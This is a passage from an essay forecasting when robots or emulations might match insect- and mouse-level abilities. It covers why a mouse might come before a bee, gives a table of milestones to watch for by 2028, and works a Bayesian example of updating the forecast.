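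Removing the weight limit would raise the mouse-level estimate to perhaps 5%, because engineers could start with a dog-sized walking robot or a household robot. Dropping the requirement to live unaided for a month would raise it further. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give forecasts that differ by a factor of ten because they set different requirements.

### Why a mouse might come before a bee

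Insect-level AI is placed before mouse-level AI because insects have smaller brains. This order makes sense for brain emulation, since a fruit fly has far fewer neurons than a mouse and researchers have already mapped the fly's brain. But Schons notes that a fly's neurons are much finer than a mouse's, so microscopes need better resolution to trace them.

Robots could easily reach mouse level before insect level. A bee's body is harder to build because it has to fly for an hour on a drop of sugar and handle wax with parts smaller than a grain of rice. A mouse can walk, which uses less power than flying and lets it stop to rest. There is also more commercial demand for a mouse's skills than for a bee's waggle dance, because a household robot would need to find things in a cluttered kitchen, squeeze past obstacles and carry objects home.

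A mouse is harder to match than a bee in one respect, because it learns and behaves more flexibly. A general method for learning from few trials would remove much of that difficulty at once, but it would not solve the battery problem for a robotic bee. The table therefore gives the mouse a slightly better chance in the real world, 2% against 1%, though that difference is too small to defend with much confidence.

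### What to watch for by 2028

Cotra and Lee were asked what would change their minds over the next two or three years, and much of their answer also applies to animal-level AI. Cotra would like graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots companies make. She would expect longer timelines if general-purpose robot control stagnated. Lee would watch the robots' cost and how easily people can repair them.

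For insects and mice, some more specific results would be useful:

| Area | Would raise the forecast | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Small flyers | A robot under 10 grams steers itself outdoors for ten minutes on its own battery | The best ones still need a wire or can't steer |
| Learning | One robot learns several new physical tasks in about ten tries each, without retraining | Robots still need dozens of demonstrations for each task |
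| Endurance | A small robot works outdoors for a month in an unfamiliar place, with no repairs | Robots still need attention every few days |
| Simulation | A fly model courts or escapes without a script, and stops when researchers shuffle its wiring | Hand-written rules still produce most of the behaviour |
| Testing | A funder announces a public test of a whole repertoire | Developers still report a few chosen tasks |

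If Eon's mouse appears in 2028, it should change a forecast only slightly unless the company reports controls such as tests with shuffled wiring. A new record on a single task should barely change the forecast.

Some of these results would justify a large change in the forecast. For example, suppose the month outdoors has an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2028 if a mouse-level robot is going to arrive by 2030, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Seeing it would multiply the odds of a mouse-level robot by 2030 by eight, raising a forecast of 2% to about 14%. Reaching 2029 without seeing it would lower the same 2% forecast to about 0.5%.
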